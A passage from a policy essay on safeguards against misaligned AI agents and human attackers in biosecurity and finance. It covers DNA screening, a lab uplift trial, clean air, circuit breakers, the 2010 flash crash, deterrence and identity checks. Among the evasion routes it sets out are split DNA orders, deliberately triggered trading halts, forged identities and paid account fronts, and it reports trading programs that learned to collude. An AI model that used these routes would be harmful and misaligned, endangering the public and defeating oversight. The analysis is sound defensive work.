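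The risk from the remaining 3% depends on what suppliers do about the other 97%. Suppose that p, the chance that one attempt succeeds in the formula from section 2, is 3%. If half of the blocked orders lead investigators to the customer, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 6% chance of getting through before being caught. If suppliers merely decline these orders and only 1% lead to the customer, the chance is about 76%. Reporting suspicious orders therefore does much more for security than only refusing them.

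### Who has to screen

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, previously voluntary, a condition of federal research funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and try to fool it. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution, which can lose its funding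 and its eligibility for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only buyers with federal money, which leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals. A future president could revise it, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to the whole American market, and two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move toward this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

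The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorized. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, whose owners may trade them in but don't have to, and about ways of altering DNA that don't begin with a synthesis order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but that an attacker might still split a dangerous order among suppliers. Both comments appear in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*.

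Outside the United States the law was less settled. The British government's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to comply. This seems plausible for large exporters, but suppliers that sell only in their home countries would not have this reason to screen.

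Suppliers who don't screen are the obvious weakness. Gammack says they may win the orders a careful competitor turns away, so the voluntary system rewards them. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA security, hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them, which is the problem of substitution again.

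Sentinel Bio therefore has a second goal, which it calls "strategic ambiguity". It wants governments and companies to disclose so little about who screens, and how well, that an attacker can't easily tell where an order would get through. This relies on the attacker's ignorance, as the diffusion of benefits did with burglars, and an AI agent could easily query a great many suppliers. Ambiguity would still help if a suspicious inquiry were likely to trigger an investigation. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that Sentinel Bio wants better ways of passing signs of misuse to the police. They also concede that, as AI agents improve, many current screening procedures may be inadequate without further fixes, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped. This concession deserves some weight because they work on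 screening for a living.

### How hard is the laboratory work?

An attacker who got past the suppliers would still have laboratory work to do. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan name materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how as steps that society can protect now, whether or not AI is involved. On know-how, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that written instructions have been available for decades, but biologists learn by watching somebody experienced and failing under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts.

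Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, so relying on attackers' lack of lab experience is a weak security strategy.

The best evidence on whether AI lowers the barrier comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had the internet without AI.

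Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

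The trial was too small to settle much. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results do make an enormous effect unlikely, which is useful to know because expectations had been high. A member of the trial team recalls in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 an OpenAI model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

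The trial was also easier than a real attack would be for a person acting alone, because participants received their materials and a working laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. Even so, five people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so the barrier stops most novices but not all.

However, the participants used older models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Better models would help little with failures caused by clumsy hands, but the transcripts suggest that bad advice caused a fair number of the failures and that part of the barrier is already shrinking.

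AI helps novices a great deal on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The gap between this result and the laboratory trial is probably a fair measure of how much the physical work still protects us, but the trial used models that companies have since replaced.

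### An agent without hands

All these studies concern people who use AI. By contrast, a misaligned agent would have plenty of knowledge but no hands to do the lab work. It would need people to work for it, knowingly or not, or a laboratory that software can operate.

| What an attacker needs | An untrained person acting alone | A misaligned AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can get much of it from AI models | Has much of it already |
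| Skilled hands | Has to learn, and usually fails | Has to hire, persuade or deceive somebody, or rent machines |
| Secrecy | Can keep the plan to himself | Depends on people and companies that keep records and may talk |
| Fear of punishment | Usually has some | May have none |

Automated laboratories are the newest item on that list. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem, set the limits and kept the laboratory running. The biggest improvement came in a round when they had also supplied better ingredients. Optimizing one well-understood reaction is far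 easier than a project that requires working out why a delicate experiment failed.

AI agents are still mediocre at that kind of judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records of real experiments up to the point where a laboratory had to decide what to do next, then graded each agent's choice against what the laboratory had done. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The test has only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and an agent that chose a different but equally good experiment would lose points. One-sentence hints improved the choices, which suggests that the agents had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Such a weakness could disappear fairly quickly.

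Access to automated laboratories is also getting easier. In March 2026 Ginkgo began to let customers describe an experiment in plain language to an AI agent, which quotes a price for running it on the company's machines, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Few customers rely on AI at the laboratory bench yet, and in a survey of 300 industry leaders that the article reports, 1% saw AI delivering value there. But such a service sells the skilled work that the novices in the trial lacked.

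A misaligned agent is probably more constrained than a trained biologist who has a laboratory and needs nobody's help. It is less clear whether the agent is more constrained than an untrained person. It can pay for skill that a novice would need years to acquire, but every payment, shipment and conversation gives somebody a chance to notice. Detection depends on whether laboratories for hire check their customers and the purpose of the work. Sentinel Bio announced only in November 2026 that it was starting a program on contract and automated laboratories. This seems the most neglected of the physical steps, and it matters more for agents than for people.

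The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. It suggests that even if American suppliers refused dangerous orders, a laboratory elsewhere might accept one for a high enough price. It adds that a superintelligence could buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or find a channel that no human had thought of. The supplement argues that any channel that lets a superintelligence do good also lets it do harm.

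That last step is true of almost any powerful tool and doesn't show how much a given defense slows the tool down. A robot laboratory needs a building, power, deliveries and repairs, and at present it needs people to install it. These may be small obstacles for an intelligence far beyond ours, but they are large ones for an agent that still rarely chooses the right next experiment. The question about foreign suppliers is harder to answer because it also applies to the agents of 2026 and to ordinary criminals.

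### Protection against any pathogen

Unlike a screening program, an air filter doesn't have to recognize a threat. It catches particles carrying a virus whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and whether or not its sequence is in any database. Ultraviolet lamps damage the genetic material that every virus and bacterium needs. A well-fitting respirator protects its wearer about as well from an unknown pathogen as from a familiar one of the same size.

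An attacker who redesigns a pathogen may get it past a database, a diagnostic test or an existing vaccine, but redesign helps much less against clean air. Measures like clean air therefore depend least on guessing what the attacker will do, and lose the least value if the attacker is cleverer than expected. They also work against natural epidemics, which are certain to come, so the money is not wasted if no attack happens. But clean indoor air does nothing about diseases that spread through food, water or insects, or that attack crops.

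If ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour and a portable filter is added that cleans it four more times an hour, the amount of virus in the air settles at about a third of its former level. A pupil who would have had a 39% chance of catching the disease from an infected classmate during the day would then have about a 15% chance.

Broad surveillance looks for any unfamiliar pathogen that is spreading. Most tests detect only a particular virus. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for anything that is growing quickly, though this costs more and produces a lot of data that someone has to interpret. The benefit is earlier detection. If cases double every five days, discovering an outbreak ten days sooner means a quarter as many cases to deal with.

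Vaccines are a somewhat less broad defense, because a manufacturer has to know the pathogen before making one, though the general method can be ready in advance. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the first vaccine against it that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce that interval to 100 days. Speed would not help against every pathogen, since developers have tried for decades to make vaccines for some diseases, such as HIV, without success.

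Not much of this is in place. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published one for infectious diseases in 2023, but building owners have to follow it only where a local code or a contract adopts it. Wastewater programs mostly test for diseases on a list. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or not. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain, by contrast, is getting a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work includes vaccines and keeping AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

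Cleaning indoor air is expensive mostly because there are so many rooms. A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. Equipping a million rooms at $500 each would cost $500 million before electricity and replacement filters, and a country has many millions of offices, shops, wards and train carriages. Storing respirators costs less than refitting buildings, but respirators help only if people get them and put them on in time. For comparison, the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings alone cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

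### Gaps an attacker could choose

Nobody will protect every building, so an attacker could pick an unprotected one. How serious this is depends on whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax hardly does, so filters in one office protect only the people in that office, and an attacker who can choose another loses nothing, as with routes A and B in section 2. Against such a threat, a government that filters the air in a few famous buildings may mostly be moving the danger elsewhere.

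With a contagious disease, the attacker chooses only where it starts. It then spreads through ordinary contacts, many of them in protected rooms. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, 60% of infections happen in schools, workplaces and other places whose owners could clean the air, and clean air prevents 80% of the infections there. Without any protection, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. That number falls to about 3,800 if half of those places have clean air, and to about 85 if all of them do.

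Even complete coverage of those places doesn't end the epidemic in this example, since each infected person still infects about 1.6 others. But it gives doctors and vaccine makers much longer to act, and masks or modest changes in behavior could then bring that number below one. Partial protection is very useful here, though it often isn't for computer networks. An attacker can still gain time before anyone notices by starting the outbreak somewhere with little protection and few doctors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how much measures like these could weaken an attack by a vastly more capable AI.

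The example assumes that the filters are running. A school might switch off an air cleaner because it is noisy, and an agent with access to a building's control system could switch off the ventilation. A portable filter with a plug and a manual switch avoids the second problem.

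## Financial safeguards and the threat of punishment

Regulators added most financial safeguards in response to a crisis or a scandal. Banks hold capital to absorb losses in recessions, and exchanges halt trading to interrupt investor panics. Banks check their customers' identities because criminals need accounts, and courts punish market manipulation because criminals fear prison. An AI agent that trades, steals or looks for weaknesses may not fit any of these patterns.

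| Safeguard | What it does | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers and stress tests | Let banks absorb losses | The shock doesn't depend on how banks have prepared |
| Circuit breakers | Halt trading after a large price move | The fall is a panic that ends when trading stops |
| Identity checks | Tie each account to a person or company | Authorities can find that person or company |
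| Market-abuse law | Punishes manipulation | Somebody intended it and fears the penalty |

### Losses that nobody aimed

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders. If a bank has lent £100 billion, using £90 billion of borrowed money and £10 billion of capital, it can lose £10 billion before its depositors and lenders lose anything. To decide how much capital is enough, supervisors run stress tests. They describe an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and calculate what each bank would lose.

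Capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause. The weak part is the estimate of how large the loss could be. Suppose five banks can each bear a loss of £10 billion. If a recession costs them £30 billion, spread evenly, each loses £6 billion and survives. If an attacker causes only £12 billion of losses, but all at one bank, that bank fails.

A bank can also fail before losses have used up its capital, if customers try to withdraw their money faster than it can sell its loans. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that had lost money on bonds, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. An agent that wanted to start such a run would have to frighten customers, and it could easily produce convincing false messages. Deposit insurance works well here because customers whose savings are guaranteed have little reason to run, whoever started the rumor. But the insurance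 has an upper limit, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above it.

Supervisors have begun to consider shocks that change in response to what firms do. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that authorities should think it more likely that several firms will be unable to operate at once, and should test for this in advance. The Bank has also run multi-round exercises in which firms learn how others reacted and then respond. These exercises are closer to facing an adaptive opponent than a fixed recession scenario is, though the participants are still firms trying to protect themselves.

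### A threshold that everyone can see

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices cross a set threshold. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a market that is falling rapidly to a run on a bank. A pause gives investors time to find out whether there is any bad news and buyers time to appear. Bongaerts and colleagues add that circuit breakers are still poorly understood.

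One difficulty is that investors know where the threshold is. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this affects prices before a halt. In the model, the more optimistic of two groups of investors borrows to buy more shares, which is reasonably safe as long as they can sell quickly when prices drop. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall might cost them more than they own. They therefore have to reduce their borrowing before trading stops by selling shares to the pessimists, who will pay less.

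Everyone can foresee this, so the lower price begins to affect trading well before the halt. As the market approaches the threshold, prices swing more widely, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading surges. These changes make the market more likely to reach the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that the breaker's presence raises the chance of triggering it.

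For example, suppose a fund manager expects shares to be 5% cheaper after a halt, and selling immediately would cost him 0.5%. With a circuit breaker in place, he does better to sell as soon as he thinks the chance of a halt is above 10%, when he could otherwise have waited. His sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt for everyone else.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with a first threshold of 5%. According to MIT Sloan, the market hit that threshold on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished the breaker. A few days of trading in a frightened market aren't enough to show how much of the fall the breaker caused. The evidence on price limits for individual shares is also mixed, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the calming effect regulators hoped for.

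The design of the trigger may also matter. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on price volatility instead of how far prices have fallen.

Trading agents could strengthen the effect by calculating the chance of a halt faster than people do. An agent could also trigger a halt deliberately. If it had bet on a fall in another market that stayed open, it could start selling when shares were already down 5%, and frightened investors' selling could cause much of the remaining fall to 7%. The breaker would then halt trading, as designed, and so carry out part of the attacker's plan.

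### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint findings that September.

Regulators traced the start of the crash to a large investor selling about $4.1 billion of contracts that track the S&P 500. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any new buyers. The contracts stopped falling when the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Many individual shares kept falling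 for a few minutes, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

That pause is probably the best example of a circuit breaker working. It worked because nobody involved wanted the crash. The program was not designed to resume the attack, and the other traders only needed a moment to see that prices were too low. Someone who wanted the crash could have waited five seconds and continued the attack.

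Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. Sarao had practiced spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about how much buying or selling there is. His orders that day made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders for these contracts on the exchange. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for an order imbalance that it called one of the conditions that led to the crash.

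The CFTC did not claim that Navinder Sarao alone caused the 2010 flash crash. The joint CFTC-SEC findings of 2010 had not mentioned him, and he had switched off his main spoofing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, an economist, Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, and Gregory Laughlin, an astrophysicist, later judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which required proof that he caused the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, after he had helped the government with other cases.

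The circuit breaker responds only to prices, so it treated the clumsy program and the deliberate deception alike. Investigators could tell them apart because Sarao traded through a broker, in an account that could be traced to him. But doing so took years, and he kept spoofing in the meantime.

### An opponent that looks for the weak point

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have studied what happens when an AI system looks for weaknesses in the financial system. Their first paper on the subject, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), named malicious use and misaligned AI as separate threats. An attacker needs to find only one weak point, while the authorities have to watch the whole system. A column in World Commerce Review, *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, also argues that supervisors can patrol only a small part of an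 almost infinitely complex system, and that someone intending harm might search for the part they have missed.

Misalignment could produce the same search without an attacker. Suppose a firm tells a trading agent to make as much money as possible within the rules. A crisis is very profitable for traders who bet correctly, so the agent might learn to make one worse. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the financial system, raised the possibility in a 2024 speech that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying a shock, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024).

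Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to study how AI affects a crisis once it has begun. The vulnerabilities are still borrowing, shortages of cash, and firms' ignorance of one another's positions, but AI changes how quickly firms act on them. In a crisis, each firm has to decide whether to stay calm or get out, and getting out helps only those who do it early. AI systems that process the same data at high speed can reach the same decision almost together. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to become faster and more severe.

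They doubt that existing safeguards will hold up well. An AI system may learn to get around circuit breakers, for example by moving to a market that has none, and the threat of punishment does little to deter an algorithm. Banning AI from finance is also unrealistic, because they expect firms to adopt it secretly even if the authorities prefer caution.

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), a column reposted by Naked Capitalism, says the authorities should build their own AI expertise and systems, and make AI a core concern of their financial stability departments. Their systems should be able to connect directly to those of private firms, so that a supervisor could ask a bank's AI how it would react to a given shock. They should set up emergency lending that starts automatically when a trigger is met, because a crisis may be over before a committee can convene. They should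 also buy critical AI functions from outside vendors.

Automatic lending is the most interesting of these proposals. Like a halt, it is triggered at a known threshold, but it could have the opposite effect, since investors who know that cash will arrive have less reason to sell first. An agent could also deliberately cause a fall to get the cheap loans, so the lender would need to know who was borrowing. The advice to use outside vendors is harder to accept, because if many supervisors and banks depend on the same few companies, an attacker could reach many of them through one company.

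Danielsson argues in slides for a 2026 course that the many worries about AI in finance, such as cyberattacks, identical models and sudden speed, map onto a few fundamental vulnerabilities. If so, a supervisor who can't predict how an agent will attack may still do a lot of good by limiting how much firms borrow and making sure they hold enough cash.

### Programs that learned not to compete

The best-known experiments on trading programs are in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulates a market where a few speculators know something about an asset's true value and can trade on it repeatedly. If they trade heavily, the price soon reflects what they know and the profit disappears. If they all trade cautiously, they share a larger profit for longer, but each is tempted to take more than the others.

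Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation and increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they still came to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

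This happened in two ways. In the first, the programs learned to treat an unexpected price as a sign that somebody had traded too heavily, and responded by trading heavily for a while. Suppose two traders each earn 10 per round when both are cautious and 6 when both are aggressive, and a trader who is aggressive while the other is cautious earns 14 for that round. If both are then aggressive for five rounds, that trader earns 14 + 5 × 6 = 44 over six rounds, compared with 60 if both had stayed cautious.

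The second way needed no such strategy. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck gave that trade a low score and stopped trying it. Since all the programs learned by the same method, they developed the same bias and all traded too cautiously.

In an opinion article for Bloomberg, Aaron Brown (2025) objected that this isn't collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the paper rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point about the word, and it exposes a gap in the law. A ban on agreements does not easily cover programs that never agreed to anything, and American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order. A court would have to decide whose intent counts when a program has learned a harmful behavior by itself.

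The experiments used simple programs in an artificial market with few traders, a very different setting from modern AI agents trading in a real market. They are good evidence that harmful coordination can arise without instructions, but not of how often it would. The misbehavior in the experiments by Dou and colleagues also makes money in a fairly ordinary way, and a regulator could look for the unusually high profits without having to prove a motive.

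### What central banks said in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England became more worried about AI within about a year. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By June 2026, Breeden was saying that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

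Breeden considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger. For markets, she asked whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of including public goals in the objectives of trading agents. This would address the cause more directly than a halt, but it requires developers to be able to give an agent the goals they intend, and that problem, known as alignment, is unsolved.

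Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments. In a letter of August 28, he warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he was particularly concerned about the few technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. An attack on one supplier could hit many banks at once, and a buffer sized for each bank separately does not account for that.

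In its November report, the Bank of England (2026) wrote that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of agents. It called cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. In July, however, the Bank had cautioned that tests do not prove that AI can break into well-defended real systems unnoticed, according to The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам*, a Russian news report.

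The same week, the Bank moved to ease an older safeguard. It announced reforms that would lower large British banks' main capital requirement by about half a percentage point in normal times, but kept the extra buffer that banks must build up for bad times at 2%, according to a Turkish report, *İngiltere Merkez Bankası, yapay zeka ve Orta Doğu risklerine dikkat çekti* (2026). Lowering the requirement is compatible with the Bank's warning about AI, since more capital would do little to stop a cyberattack.

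### Whom the threat of punishment reaches

Punishment deters when the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain. A fraudster who has a 10% chance of being caught, and who would pay £20 million to stay out of prison, faces an expected penalty equivalent to losing £2 million. If the fraud would bring in £1 million, he does better to stay honest. This calculation applies only to someone who has money, values freedom and expects to be around for the trial.

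An AI agent has no body to imprison, and it may value money only as a means to something else. A fine might still slow it down by taking away resources. Its developers can also penalize lawbreaking during training, which may work well, but then the training restrains the agent rather than the threat of punishment, and a misaligned agent is by definition one whose training did not have the intended effect.

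The people around the agent are easier to deter than the agent itself. An agent needs computers to run on, an account to hold money, and a broker to trade through, and the companies that provide these have assets, licenses and managers with reputations to lose. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI did damage, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Britain already makes named senior managers in finance personally accountable for their areas.

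Liability can make a company act against an agent that it doesn't know about. Suppose one in every thousand of a broker's customers is a front for an AI agent, and for each front there is a 10% chance that regulators find out and fine the broker £5 million. The expected fine is £500 per customer. A check that costs £50 per customer and catches half of the fronts cuts the expected fine by £250, so the broker pays for it. Without the fine, the check would only add to the broker's costs, and a competitor that skipped it would undercut the broker, just as suppliers that don't screen DNA orders undercut those that do.

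Punishment has limits. A fine larger than everything a company owns deters it no more than one just large enough to ruin it, and losses from a financial crisis can exceed any company's assets. If an agent runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines, there may be no supplier to punish, since the machines' owners are victims too. Severe penalties could also discourage companies from admitting what their agents have done, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it largely because OpenAI came forward.

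### Identity checks and price limits

Banks and brokers must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious payments. An AI agent outside the financial system has to get past these checks to hold ordinary money. It can forge an identity, persuade or pay a person to open an account in their own name, or use services that don't run these checks.

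Forgery is getting easier. The Insider reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has worried that some banks still approve large transfers based on a spoken phrase that AI can imitate. Suppose a check stops 95% of forged applications, and an agent keeps applying to different banks. If 10% of its failed applications lead an investigator to it, the formula from section 2 gives it about a 35% chance of opening an account before it is caught. If only 0.1% do, its chance is about 98%. As with DNA orders, reporting forged applications matters more than refusing them.

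Criminals have long paid people to lend their names to bank accounts, and banks have a discouraging record of stopping them. In 2024 the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. One network had moved more than $470 million through the bank, mostly by depositing cash into accounts in other people's names, and had given bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. An AI agent could find such helpers online, but the police can question them, and the threat of punishment can deter them even if it can't deter the agent.

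Cryptocurrency offers a way around the checks, because anyone, including a program, can create a wallet without permission. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check their customers, but an agent could avoid them by buying only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency directly, as some sellers of computing power do. The checks therefore hinder an agent without shutting it out.

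Even with these holes, identity checks seem to be a stronger barrier than price limits against an agent outside the system. After a price limit stops trading, the agent can return when trading resumes, and knowing the threshold can even help it. If its account is closed, the agent has to replace it, and the old account leaves a trail to whoever supplied it.

An identity check would not catch an agent that a financial firm has installed itself, because the agent trades under the firm's name with the firm's money. A trading halt would still stop it for a while, regardless of who owned it, and so would the firm's own limits on how much it may trade. A misaligned agent that already has an account on a company's network poses the same problem.

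That case is becoming more common. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator. Among the firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's committee still considers the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions.

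Customers are starting to use agents too, and some banks have restricted automated access to accounts. According to Business Quarter, firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Today's checks establish only whom the system represented, and only if the customer knows what the agent is doing.

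## Physical limits, shutdown and recovery

An AI agent may fool a bank clerk or study a fraud filter until it finds a gap, but it can't run on a computer without power. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have proposed building more defenses on limits like this, which greater intelligence does not remove. If those defenses fail, somebody may have to shut down an AI system along with the networks or power stations it uses, and people would have to get by without them.

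### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND looked for such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, builds on the idea. It treats a superintelligent agent as one more attacker for security engineers to plan for, extremely capable but still limited in information, computation and physical action.

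The one-time pad is the clearest example of a limit on information. It is a list of random digits that a sender and a receiver share in advance and use once. To send the code 7305 with the pad 6942, the sender adds the digits in pairs and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 3247. The receiver subtracts the pad in the same way and gets 7305 back. Someone who intercepts 3247 learns nothing about the code, because each of the 10,000 possible codes has exactly one pad that would turn it into 3247. If the code were 1111, the pad would be 2136. More computing power doesn't help, because the intercepted message doesn't contain the answer.

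Ordinary encryption uses a much shorter key and relies on a limit on computation. An attacker could in principle try every key, but a common key length allows about 10<sup>77</sup> of them. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about 10<sup>53</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. But this protection assumes that there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer would provide a shortcut against some widely used methods, which post-quantum algorithms are meant to replace.

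Prediction also has limits. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until nobody can predict the outcome, and that no measurement can remove some of these uncertainties. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days. An agent planning a long campaign would therefore face some uncertainty however intelligent it was.

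Vermeer and Heitzenrater combine several limits in a story about two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI adversary named AIvan that tries to read their messages. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against leaking radio signals, adopt post-quantum algorithms and finally switch to a one-time pad. The researchers hypothesize that each layer makes the attacker use more time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, though they don't claim that such defenses are perfect.

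A secret is probably the easiest thing to protect in this way. A one-time pad has to be as long as all the messages it protects combined, and somebody has to deliver it securely. That is practical for orders to a few power stations but not for a hospital's daily traffic. Secrecy also does not ensure that equipment such as a water pump stays running.

Defenders face mathematical limits too, since no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. This is one reason to restrict what an agent can reach instead of trying to predict everything it might do.

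### Sound principles in faulty systems

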